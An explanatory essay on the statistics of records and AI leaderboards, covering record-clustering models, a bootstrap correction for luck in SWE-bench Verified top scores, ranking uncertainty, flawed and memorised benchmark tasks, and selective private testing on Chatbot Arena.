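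The test is less simple than that, because steady improvement does not always make records cluster. In *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend*, Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) calculated how often two consecutive attempts both set records. Under steady improvement, this happens less often than independence predicts if scores are normally distributed or have a ceiling, and slightly more often if they are exponentially distributed. Only heavy tails produce strong clustering. In simulations with a tail exponent of 2, back-to-back records were about three times as common as under independence. For benchmark scores with nearly normal noise, steady improvement should therefore spread records out. The other half of the test also fails, since Krug's review shows that records stay independent as attempts grow in Yang's model.

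Dependence between records would still be evidence against pure growth in attempts. But finding none wouldn't favour either explanation, because records are also independent when scores follow a Gumbel distribution and improve steadily.

Applying such a test also requires data on failures. Berdahl and colleagues point out that many series include only the records, not the attempts that fell short. Two records a year apart could have ten failures between them or ten thousand. Wergen describes the same difficulty in athletics, where leaderboards list only a few very good performances and the total number of attempts is hard to determine.

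Berdahl and colleagues tested Yang's model on 171 series from sport, games, biology and technology, containing 5,278 records. If attempts grow exponentially, the waits between records should follow an exponential distribution. They rejected that distribution for about 35% of the series. The waits in the other series implied growth rates of at most 0.8%, and they concluded that factors besides growth in attempts must also contribute to the records.

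That conclusion is plausible, but the growth rate is easy to misread because it depends on the length of a period. Growth of 0.8% per period implies an average wait of about 125 periods between records. If a period were a year, ten records would take more than a thousand years, so the period must be much shorter for most of these series. If it is a day, attempts grow about 18-fold a year. That would be far too fast for a population, which would be the stronger reason to doubt that growing numbers explain those records. In any case, an exponential fit is weak evidence for Yang's model, since steady improvement with Gumbel scores produces the same waits.

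A record curve can miss changes in the rest of the field, as marathon times show. Berdahl and colleagues collected the times of the top 100 men and the top 100 women from the New York, Boston, Chicago, London and Berlin marathons. New York's course record fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. The top runners' times improved rapidly at first and were close together by the early 1980s. After 1983 their average time got slower and the spread widened, while the record hardly moved.

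In most of the races, the distribution of top-100 times changed in the early years and then became fairly stable. The later years broadly fit a fixed distribution, but the times are not independent draws from it, because about 14% of the top 100 athletes in one year were also in the top 100 of the same race the year before. In other sports, a few people set most of the records, such as the four athletes who set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault. Entries on AI leaderboards are not independent either, since many share an approach.

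### Testing for progress with annual bests

Including the years in which nobody set a record makes a better test possible. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, used the best result of every year in each event. They assumed that these annual bests followed a bell curve that didn't change over time. They predicted the single best result of a later period from the average and standard deviation of an earlier one. If the later best beat the prediction by a wide margin, they attributed the difference to real progress.

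Men's results from the German championships of 1973 to 1984 gave mostly good predictions of the best results of 1985 to 1996 in 22 events. Only four events fell clearly outside the expected range, all with better results than predicted: the discus, the 110-metre hurdles and the two long walking races.

Gembris and colleagues used world-level results from the 1980s to predict those of the 1990s in 19 events. Eleven results fell outside the range that chance would allow. Nine were better than predicted, and two, the discus and the hammer, were worse. In the 110-metre hurdles, the prediction was equivalent to 12.92 seconds and the actual best was 12.91. In the 5,000 metres, the actual best was about 17 seconds faster than the prediction. They concluded that real improvement had occurred in 20% to 50% of world events.

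Gembris and colleagues' method doesn't fully separate improvement from growing attempts, because a larger pool of athletes also raises the annual bests. They describe adding participants as compressing the time axis, so that each year contains more years' worth of chance. The effect is usually small. German reunification increased the population from about 60 million to 80 million, but it changed the championships little except in the walking events, which former East German athletes then dominated.

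Sudden changes in record-setting suggest causes other than a slowly growing pool of athletes. Wergen notes that long-distance records improved drastically after the introduction of EPO, a blood-doping drug, while new records in throwing events almost stopped once laboratories could detect anabolic steroids.

### Records among 6.8 million attempts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected nine datasets that include attempts that set no record, with about 6.8 million attempts on 6,700 tasks in total. For each task, they put the attempts in order and marked each one that beat all earlier attempts.

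| Dataset | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks (Papers with Code) | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical prediction contests (DREAM) | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science contests (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science contests (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
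| Programming contests on NP-hard problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 lap speeds | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

In all nine cases, the number of records grew faster than ln *n* but slower than *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would produce about ln *n* records, and a constant chance of a record on every attempt would produce records in proportion to *n*. The chance of a record therefore fell as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than 1/*n*.

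Records also came in bursts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it typically had to wait for the next one. Independent draws don't produce this link, and neither does steady improvement with normally distributed scores, which spreads records out. The number of records also varied much more from task to task than it would if records were independent. Differences between tasks may explain part of both findings. If some tasks are easy to improve on and others hard, pooling them makes successive waits tend to be similar in length.

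Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which people build on the current best solution. A solution has many components, and its score is a weighted sum of the components' scores. Each attempt is either radical, drawing new random scores for every component, or incremental, keeping the best solution so far and redrawing one component's score. If an incremental attempt beats that component's previous best, the solution sets a record, and the search moves on to the next component.

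In the model, records come in bursts because a component that nobody has worked on yet is easy to improve. Soon after a record, the search is on a fresh component, so another record is likely. Each failed attempt to improve that component suggests that its current version is already good, and the expected wait for the next record grows.

After a record, the chance of waiting at least *w* more attempts for the next one falls roughly as 1/*w*. Over *n* attempts, the average wait is then about ln *n*, so the number of records grows like *n*/ln *n*. At 1,000 attempts this is about 145 records, up to a constant factor, compared with 7.5 for independent draws. As long as some attempts are incremental, their share changes only the constant factor.

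In this model nobody becomes more skilled, since every new component comes from the same fixed distribution. Solutions still improve because each one builds on those before it. The scores have no noise, so every record is a better solution rather than a lucky run. The model describes cumulative search and does not capture the winner's curse.

In the AI data, published algorithms set records more often than they would if each were an independent draw from one fixed distribution. But the AI dataset contributes only 0.15% of all the attempts, and its average of 27 attempts per task makes it hard to distinguish one growth law from another. It also covers only reported results, and a paper may report the best of many private trials. If the number of trials grows, records become more frequent even if the algorithms are no better. For example, if each paper reported the best of 10% more trials than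 the one before, 27 equally good algorithms would set 5.2 records on average instead of 3.9. Record counts also don't measure how large the gains were.

Yin and Wang test their model's prediction that records come faster when everyone can see the best solution. Some of the programming contests on NP-hard problems (problems with no known fast exact method) hid all solutions for the first two days and then opened them. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed phases over the same interval. In Kaggle contests, where competitors couldn't see the leader's solution, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as 1/*n*.

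They suggest that open AI development should likewise produce records faster than closed development, and that the leading laboratory in a closed field should keep an advantage. They did not test this on AI laboratories. All competitors in the contests had the same task, but laboratories also differ in computing power and data, so a leading laboratory could keep setting records for reasons the model leaves out.

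## How much of the top score on a public leaderboard is luck?

Luck accounted for about one of the 79 percentage points scored by the leaders of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Xu and colleagues could estimate this because the result of every task is public for every entry, including entries that never set a record. Their copy of the leaderboard covers 173 entries on 500 tasks each, or 86,500 passes and failures.

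The two entries tied for first place at 79.2% both use Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus model, with different agent software. The correction for luck lowers their score to 78.3%. The third-place entry drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' lead over it shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

### How to estimate the luck

With an endless supply of similar tasks, one could estimate the luck in a top score by drawing many sets of 500 tasks, ranking the entries on each, and comparing each winner's score with its long-run average. Only one set of 500 exists, so Xu and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard technique that uses the available data in place of the unseen supply. They treat each entry's score on all 500 tasks as its true score, and use smaller leaderboards drawn from those tasks in place of the public one.

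1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per task and one column per entry, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some tasks come up twice and others never. Each row keeps the results of all 173 entries on that task.
3. Score and rank the entries on the drawn tasks alone.
4. Take the winner of this small leaderboard and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
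5. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

Suppose that on one draw the entry with 78.8% on the full benchmark scores 81.0% and comes first. It contributes a difference of 2.2 points. On another draw a different entry may win, and its own full score is then the one to subtract. With *n* for the number of tasks in the benchmark and *m* for the number drawn, the correction is

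$$\text{correction} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \times \text{average of}\,\big(\text{winner's score on } m \text{ tasks} - \text{its score on all } n\big)$$

The calculation uses a square root because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so luck affects scores more on a leaderboard of 268 tasks than on one of 500. On SWE-bench Verified, the average difference is about 1.5 points before this step and 1.1 after it. The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on, and each correction applies to whichever entry holds that place.

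### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, here 500. This works well for an average but poorly for the top score in a close contest. Two entries with the same true score will almost always score slightly differently on the real benchmark because of noise. The bootstrap treats those observed scores as the true ones, so the luckier entry has an advantage in every redrawn leaderboard. It wins most of them without much new luck, which makes the estimated inflation too low.

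This problem remains on larger benchmarks. Adding tasks shrinks the chance gap between the two entries, but it shrinks the noise in the redrawn leaderboards at the same rate, so the gap affects the results as much as before. The *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap redraws each leaderboard with fewer tasks than the benchmark has. This makes the noise much larger than the chance gap, while a real gap of several points is still detectable.

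For two equally good entries with independent, normally distributed noise, the share of the true inflation that the bootstrap finds on average works out as

$$\text{share found} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + m/n}}$$

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains (*m* = *n*) and recovers 71% of the inflation, however large the benchmark. Drawing 268 tasks out of 500 recovers 81%, and drawing 41 recovers 96%. Xu and colleagues simulated two entries half a point apart and got almost the same shares, 82% and 96%.

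The correction provably removes the main part of the inflation as the benchmark grows, provided that *m* also grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of *n*. With the paper's choice of *m* = *n*^0.9, that fraction shrinks so slowly that it would reach one tenth only on a benchmark of ten billion tasks. At realistic sizes, some of the inflation in a close contest stays in the score.

Very small draws have the opposite fault, because they blur real differences. When Xu and colleagues simulated two entries ten points apart, the better one nearly always won and the true inflation was only 0.008 points. The method subtracted 0.18 points with draws of 268 tasks and 0.82 with draws of 41. Xu and colleagues fixed the exponent at 0.9 before looking at any results. In all 14 benchmarks they studied, it gives a smaller correction than the lower exponents they tried, which went down to 0.4. For first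 place on SWE-bench Verified, the lower exponents give corrections of up to 1.91 points.

### Why one table gives 0.90 points and another gives 1.12

In their main results, Xu and colleagues list a correction of 0.90 points for the two entries tied for first on SWE-bench Verified, but their robustness appendix lists 1.12. Both numbers come from the same calculation. The correction is 1.12 points for first place and works out at about 0.68 for second. The main table gives each tied entry the average of the two, and the appendix leaves out this averaging.

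The 1.12 figure better indicates how inflated a first-place score tends to be, but it is probably still a little low. When Xu and colleagues simulated a benchmark modelled on this one, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The real tasks give a similar result. The winner on one half of SWE-bench Verified scored 1.96 points lower on the other half. Halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about √2, so inflation on the full benchmark would be roughly 1.4 points.

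### Two checks on the correction

The split-half test is close to a fresh retest. Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks of each of their 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times per benchmark. Each time, they ranked the entries and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the selected entries on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

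The results are much rougher for the smallest benchmarks. On the 50 instruction-following tasks of LiveBench, a language-model test, each half had only 25 tasks. The winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed 4.6 of those points. On the 50 airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, which tests agents on customer service, the winner's score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9.

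Xu and colleagues also built 100 artificial benchmarks in which they knew every entry's true score. They gave the 173 entries abilities like those on SWE-bench Verified and made the same tasks easy or hard for all of them. They then compared four ways of correcting the winner's score.

| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points too high | 1.97 |
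| *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap | 0.21 too high | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 too high | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage towards the field | 1.10 too high | 1.75 |
| Split halves, rescaled | 0.06 too high | 1.64 |

The last column is the root mean square error, which counts errors in both directions. The bootstrap corrections remove most of the bias but reduce the typical error by only about a fifth. So 78.3% is a fairer estimate of the leaders' true score than 79.2%, but it could easily be wrong by a point and a half either way.

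Shrinkage does badly here, probably because the 173 entries range from very weak to very strong. The noise in any single score is small compared with that spread, so the method lowers the winner's score by only 0.3 points. It doesn't account for how many strong entries are near the top.

### Why the correction is smaller than the standard error

A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, but the correction for luck in the top score is only about one point. If the ten best entries had equal true scores and independent results, the top score would on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high.

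Two things bring this down. First, the entries share much of their luck, which the bootstrap allows for automatically because each drawn row contains every entry's result on the same task. A correlation of about 0.84 between the ten entries' scores could explain the whole difference by itself, and that is plausible when several of them use the same model. But the leading entries also differ in true score, and a clearly better winner needs little luck, as the simulation with a ten-point gap showed.

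The standard error applies to an entry that someone picked before seeing any results, while the correction is how much picking the top score inflates the result on average.

### Fourteen benchmarks

The estimated inflation for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and exceeds one point in seven of them. SWE-bench Verified would be an eighth if its estimate were 1.12 points instead of 0.90. The table lists 11 of the 14 benchmarks, and its last column counts the entries that the data can't clearly separate from the leader.

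| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.90 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
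| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections. The number of entries matters much less. AlpacaEval 2 has 208 entries and a correction of half a point, while the airline test has seven entries and a correction of three points. The size of the lead also matters. The telecom test has no more tasks than the retail test, but its correction is small because its leader is far ahead. That small correction depends on treating the 114 telecom tasks as independent, though they cover only three types of customer problem. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within a type to be correlated, the correction grew from 0.18 to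 1.05 points.

When several entries are about equally good, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks, just as it does for the standard error. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that an inflation of *ε* points requires about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{25.1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

tasks. The constant is the first-place correction multiplied by √500. Getting down to one point would take 631 tasks, to half a point 2,522, and to a tenth of a point about 63,000. The rule assumes that the entries and the kind of task stay the same, and it is least reliable where the leader has a clear advantage.

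Good tasks take a lot of work to produce. To select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. At the same yield, 2,522 tasks would require about 8,600 candidates and more than 25,000 reviews.

### What a small lead is worth

The SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.90 points by which Xu and colleagues estimate the top score is inflated. They advise developers to claim a new state of the art only if they lead by more than that. The comparison is rough because their estimate is for the leaderboard in February 2026, which had fewer entries when each of the 2025 records was set.

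A four-task lead on a 500-task benchmark is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one. If two equally good entries get different results on 40 of the tasks, each of those 40 is like a coin toss between them, and one entry will finish at least four tasks ahead of the other about 64% of the time.

Luck matters less for the year as a whole because it doesn't add up from one record to the next. Each record contains its own inflation, so the rise between two records includes only the difference between their inflations. The 13 rises totaled at least 8 points. The middle one was 0.8 points, and scores on 500 tasks move in steps of 0.2, so six rises were at least 1.0 points each and the other six at least 0.2. Even if the record at the start of the year contained no luck, an inflation of one or two points at the end would explain at most a quarter of the total rise.

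### Which entry is really the best?

The same redrawn leaderboards show how secure each place is. The top two entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, with ties shared equally. Xu and colleagues then give each entry a range of places that covers at least 80% of its results.

| Place | Entry | Score | Correction | Places in the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
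| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1 to 6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 0.60 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.69 | 2 to 13 |
| 5–7 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3 to 15 |
| 5–7 | EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3 to 15 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 76.8% | 0.63 | 3 to 16 |

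Entries are sorted into tiers from the top of the leaderboard down. Each entry joins the current tier if all the intervals in that tier, including its own, share at least one place. Otherwise, it starts the next tier. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified has thirteen entries, and the place their intervals share is sixth.

The number 13 depends on how much of the results the intervals cover and on whether tasks from the same software project are correlated. The leading tier grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals instead of 80%, and to 29 with 99% intervals. It shrinks to four if tasks from the same project are correlated. That correlation barely changes the correction (1.16 points instead of 1.12), so the estimate of how much the top score is inflated is much firmer than the estimate of how many entries could deserve it. The intervals describe how places vary in small redrawn leaderboards, and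 they do not guarantee that the true best entry is in the leading tier.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a method for listing a leaderboard's possible winners so that the list includes the true best entry at least 95% of the time. The method adapts a technique called multiple comparisons with the best, which compares each entry with its strongest rival and drops the entry only if the data show that it is worse. The threshold for dropping an entry accounts for the many comparisons made at once. An ordinary confidence interval around each separate score doesn't give this guarantee, because it ignores how the winner was picked.

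The tests used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight language models. Over repeated draws of the test questions, the top-ranked model was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The lists of possible winners that included the best model at least 95% of the time contained 8 to 35 models.

These percentages are more alarming for a reader who wants to know which model deserves first place than for one choosing a model to use. When many models are nearly equal, the top-ranked one is probably not the best, but it is also unlikely to be much worse. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues with two entries half a point apart, the worse entry won 43% of the time, but anyone who picked it lost only half a point. A list of the entries that could be the best therefore belongs with a corrected score for the top entry, which shows what performance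 to expect from it.

### Does the winner do better on most tasks?

Even a winner that owes nothing to luck may be better only on average. Oh (2026), in *Position*, another ICML paper, examined ten public leaderboards that combine results from several datasets or subjects. SWE-bench was not among them. Oh compared the top models in pairs (the top 20 on most leaderboards) and applied three tests to the one with the better average:

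- Effect size: its average advantage should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the advantage from dataset to dataset.
- Win rate: it should do better on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Breakdown point: reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the better-scoring model fails any of the three. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, to 75% on a set of time-series forecasting tasks. The average over the ten leaderboards is 54%, but the leaderboards for forecasting and for tables of data raise it. On MMLU and LiveBench, the two that test language models on text, fewer than half of the comparisons were fragile. On MMLU, fragility was worst among the ten highest-scoring models, where claims of a new state of the art are most common.

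Oh also argues that adding tasks doesn't fix this, because the MMLU results were about as fragile with seven subjects as with all 57. This is consistent with the rule that four times the tasks halve the inflation, because Oh's tests measure how uneven a model's advantage is from subject to subject, and they don't get stricter or more lenient as subjects are added. A larger benchmark can estimate an uneven advantage more precisely without making it more even. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, likewise found that model rankings on MMLU change substantially between subjects.

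Oh recommends that a paper whose method has the lowest average error say exactly that, or say that it "ranks first on this benchmark", and report the win rate and effect size alongside. Oh thinks authors won't do this on their own, since bold claims help a paper through review, and calls on conferences to ask for it. The advice would also suit SWE-bench entries, where one score averages results from 12 software projects.

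### What the correction leaves out

Xu and colleagues count only published entries, so their method misses any versions that developers never submit. If a team ran its agent five times and submitted the best run, the method would count one entry. Given the run-to-run spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, picking the best of five runs adds about 1.7 points, more than the method's correction for first place.

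The bootstrap resamples tasks from a table of fixed results and never reruns the agent. Its estimate of luck includes randomness that affects each task separately, because that randomness is already in the table, but it can't show how much of a score would change on a rerun. It also misses anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a faulty server or a software update.

Scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to sampling. If developers repeatedly adjust their agents to the same 500 tasks, or a model has seen the solutions in training, the scores can diverge from performance on new tasks. This advantage shows up in almost any resample of those 500 tasks, so a bootstrap can't distinguish it from real ability. Retesting on new tasks would expose it.

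### How the benchmark stands at the end of 2026

For SWE-bench Verified, these other errors are now larger than luck. Before it stopped reporting scores in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation` in one task. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

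An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The 95% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5 by June leaves only 25 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 remembered that the release notes for the Django web framework mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required.

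Luck has less room at 95% than it had at 79%, while the flawed tasks cover more than 16 points of the scale.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after five months. In July, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The best score on the public part of the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. Developers have kept quoting both benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported scores on them with a footnote that its checks had flagged signs of memorisation in a subset of the problems.

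Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain, and how the scores change on a cleaner subset. OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks without labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone could delete the flawed rows from the table of 86,500 results and recompute the ranking and the correction.

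## What happens when developers test many versions and publish only the best?

When a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best, outsiders see one score but not the number of attempts. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models by voting. It opened in 2023 as a university project and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Developers can test unreleased models there under code names, and in 2025 a dispute began over how much this helps them.

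A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses which two models to pair.

### How votes become a rating

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from pairwise results. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

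$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 10 points above its opponent should win 51.4% of the votes, and one rated 100 points above should win 64%. Arena's software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so the same share of wins earns a higher rating against strong opponents than against weak ones.

Rating gaps near the top of the leaderboard are narrow. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time of the study, the first-place model was winning only 58% of its votes against the twentieth-place model. That is a gap of 56 rating points, or about three points per place.

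Each rating contains noise because the number of votes is limited. For evenly matched models, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the standard error after *n* votes as

$$SE \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

rating points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its published policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard, which gives a standard error of 11 points. A model that deserves to win 500 of its 1,000 votes could easily win 516, and those 16 extra votes would raise its rating by 11 points.

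### Why publishing only the best breaks the rating

The Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the recorded votes fairly represent how a model performs against its opponents. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model under different code names, each with a 50% chance of winning any vote. After 1,000 votes each, the luckiest copy will typically have won about 532. If the developer releases that copy and Arena rates it on those votes, its rating will be about 22 points too high. The 1,000 votes are genuine, but they are a biased sample because the developer discarded the 26,000 votes on the other copies.

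On average, the best of 27 attempts scores 2.0 standard errors above the true score. The standard error is 11 points, so luck adds 22 points, or about seven places at three points per place.

More votes reduce the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes per copy, the best of 27 gains about 13 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the noise by resampling 4,676 real Arena votes. With 3,464 votes per model, the median at leaderboard launch, the best of 27 gains about 10 points. With a median of 163 votes per model, it gains 45 points.

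### The private versions before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million votes and examined 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers tested many versions in private and could choose which scores to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers collected their own sample. From January to March 2025 they crawled 5,864 of the site's paired comparisons and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. They attributed 27 private versions on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions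 from academic laboratories.

The count of 27 relies on answers that identify each model's family. For seven of the 27, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, the evidence is between one and four answers each that identified the model as Llama, Meta's model family. Other companies also build models from Llama, so some of the seven could be theirs. Leaving out all seven would make little difference to the estimated gain from luck, because the best of 20 identical copies would still gain about 20 points.

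Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, after the private tests. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 private versions released one model publicly, which ranked second. That entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta offered a different model for download. Arena responded that it was changing its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future", in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The swap is a separate problem from the private tests, because even a perfectly measured score is of little use to people who can't get the model that was tested.

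Singh and colleagues suspect that providers were testing several versions at once well before 2025. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a new Gemini version took it back a day later. Because a developer is unlikely to build and test a new model in a week, Singh and colleagues infer that Google had several versions in testing. On a record curve, these three results would look like three advances in eight days.

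### How much of the gain is luck?

Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they simulated the process. They gave a family of versions an average true score of 1200, generated votes, fitted the ratings and kept the highest. With 20 versions, the best rating was about 50 points above the baseline.

That is the corrected figure. The first version of the paper also gave a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and a summary box in the May 2025 revision still does. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 10 versions gains less than the best of 20.

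Even a 50-point gain is far more than luck alone would produce. If 20 identical copies each received 3,000 votes, the best one would gain about 12 points. To reach 50 points with the same number of votes, the versions' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 26 points. Most of the simulated gain therefore comes from how much the researchers assumed the versions differ.

An appendix to the paper gives the combined gain. If *v* is the standard deviation of the true scores and *s* is the standard error of each rating, the published scores have a standard deviation of √(*v*² + *s*²), and the best of them rises in proportion. Singh and colleagues call the whole rise bias, but only part of it is luck. When both sources follow a bell curve, the winner's gain divides between them in proportion to their variances:

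$$\text{real gain} = e_N \frac{v^2}{\sqrt{v^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = e_N \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{v^2+s^2}}$$

The table applies these formulas to 27 versions with 1,000 votes each, where the expected best *e_N* is 2.0 and *s* is 11 points.

| Standard deviation of the versions' true scores | Gain in the published rating | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 22.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
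| 10 | 29.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 63.8 | 56.3 | 7.6 |

The more the versions differ, the larger the published gain and the smaller the part of it due to luck. A gain well above 22 points requires real differences between versions.

Luck can still rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose company A tests 27 versions whose true scores average 1200 with a standard deviation of 10, while company B enters one model with a true score of 1220. On average, A's highest-rated version gets a rating of about 1230 and ranks above B's model, although its true score is only about 1213. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar contest, in which a family of models with a lower average overtook a stronger family that entered only one model.

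### Two tests on the live site

They also tried private testing themselves in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The 95% intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The scores of two identical copies of a model would typically differ by about 12 points, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so noise alone could explain the result. A developer who always published the higher of the two scores would gain about 6 points on average.

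They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's own selection. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. Noise alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the two versions probably differ in quality. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 72 points.

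### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the test gave no evidence that identical models get substantially different scores. The arithmetic above supports this. The operators had also shared the intervals with the researchers, who left them out of the original report. The overlap is less reassuring for readers who go by rank, because Arena did not allow tied ranks in early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, so one copy could still finish several places above the other.

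The operators also rejected the charge of favouritism. They said that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that larger laboratories test more because they build more models. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Their testing policy had been public since March 2024, but they promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all providers may test several versions. Equal permission does little for providers that don't know they have it, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the academic laboratories didn't know.

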